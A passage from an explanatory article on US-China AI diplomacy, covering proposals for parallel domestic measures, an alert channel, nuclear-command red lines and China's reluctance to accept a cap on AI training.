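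Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have suggested measures that each country adopts at home in parallel, so that neither government would have to trust the other or admit its inspectors. The two countries adopted similar rules on companion chatbots without a treaty, but only because each government already wanted them. A Chinese leader who did not fear powerful models would have no domestic reason to match an American cap on training.

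Amodei proposed a broader plan to the Security Council, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Systems for governments to verify each other's commitments would come next, and a global alert system last. Washington and Beijing have started with an alert channel, the part of his plan that requires the least restraint.

Chinese proposals are mostly modest as well. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises that simulate an AI emergency. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the Lima commitment to Russia, Britain and France, and have China and the United States agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, since he considers a total ban there unrealistic. An essay from the China Institutes of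 Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the state, describes the danger in stronger terms, warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States can lead the world toward effective rules. The newsletter that summarizes these views notes that they are not official policy.

None of these scholars proposes a cap on training. One reason may be China's wider attitude to arms control. Beijing has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger nuclear arsenals first. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. So McGuire's doubts have some basis, but the suspension also shows that Beijing treats such talks as a favor it can withdraw, which is different from cheating on a signed agreement.

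Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, emphasizes China's distrust of deals with a stronger power. A weaker state may expect the stronger one to use an agreement to preserve its lead and to abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. If this explains Beijing's caution, the American lead makes Beijing less likely to sign a pause, even though it makes a pause easier to enforce, as in Gan's model. Each new export control would then strengthen the suspicion that a limit on AI is another way to keep China behind.
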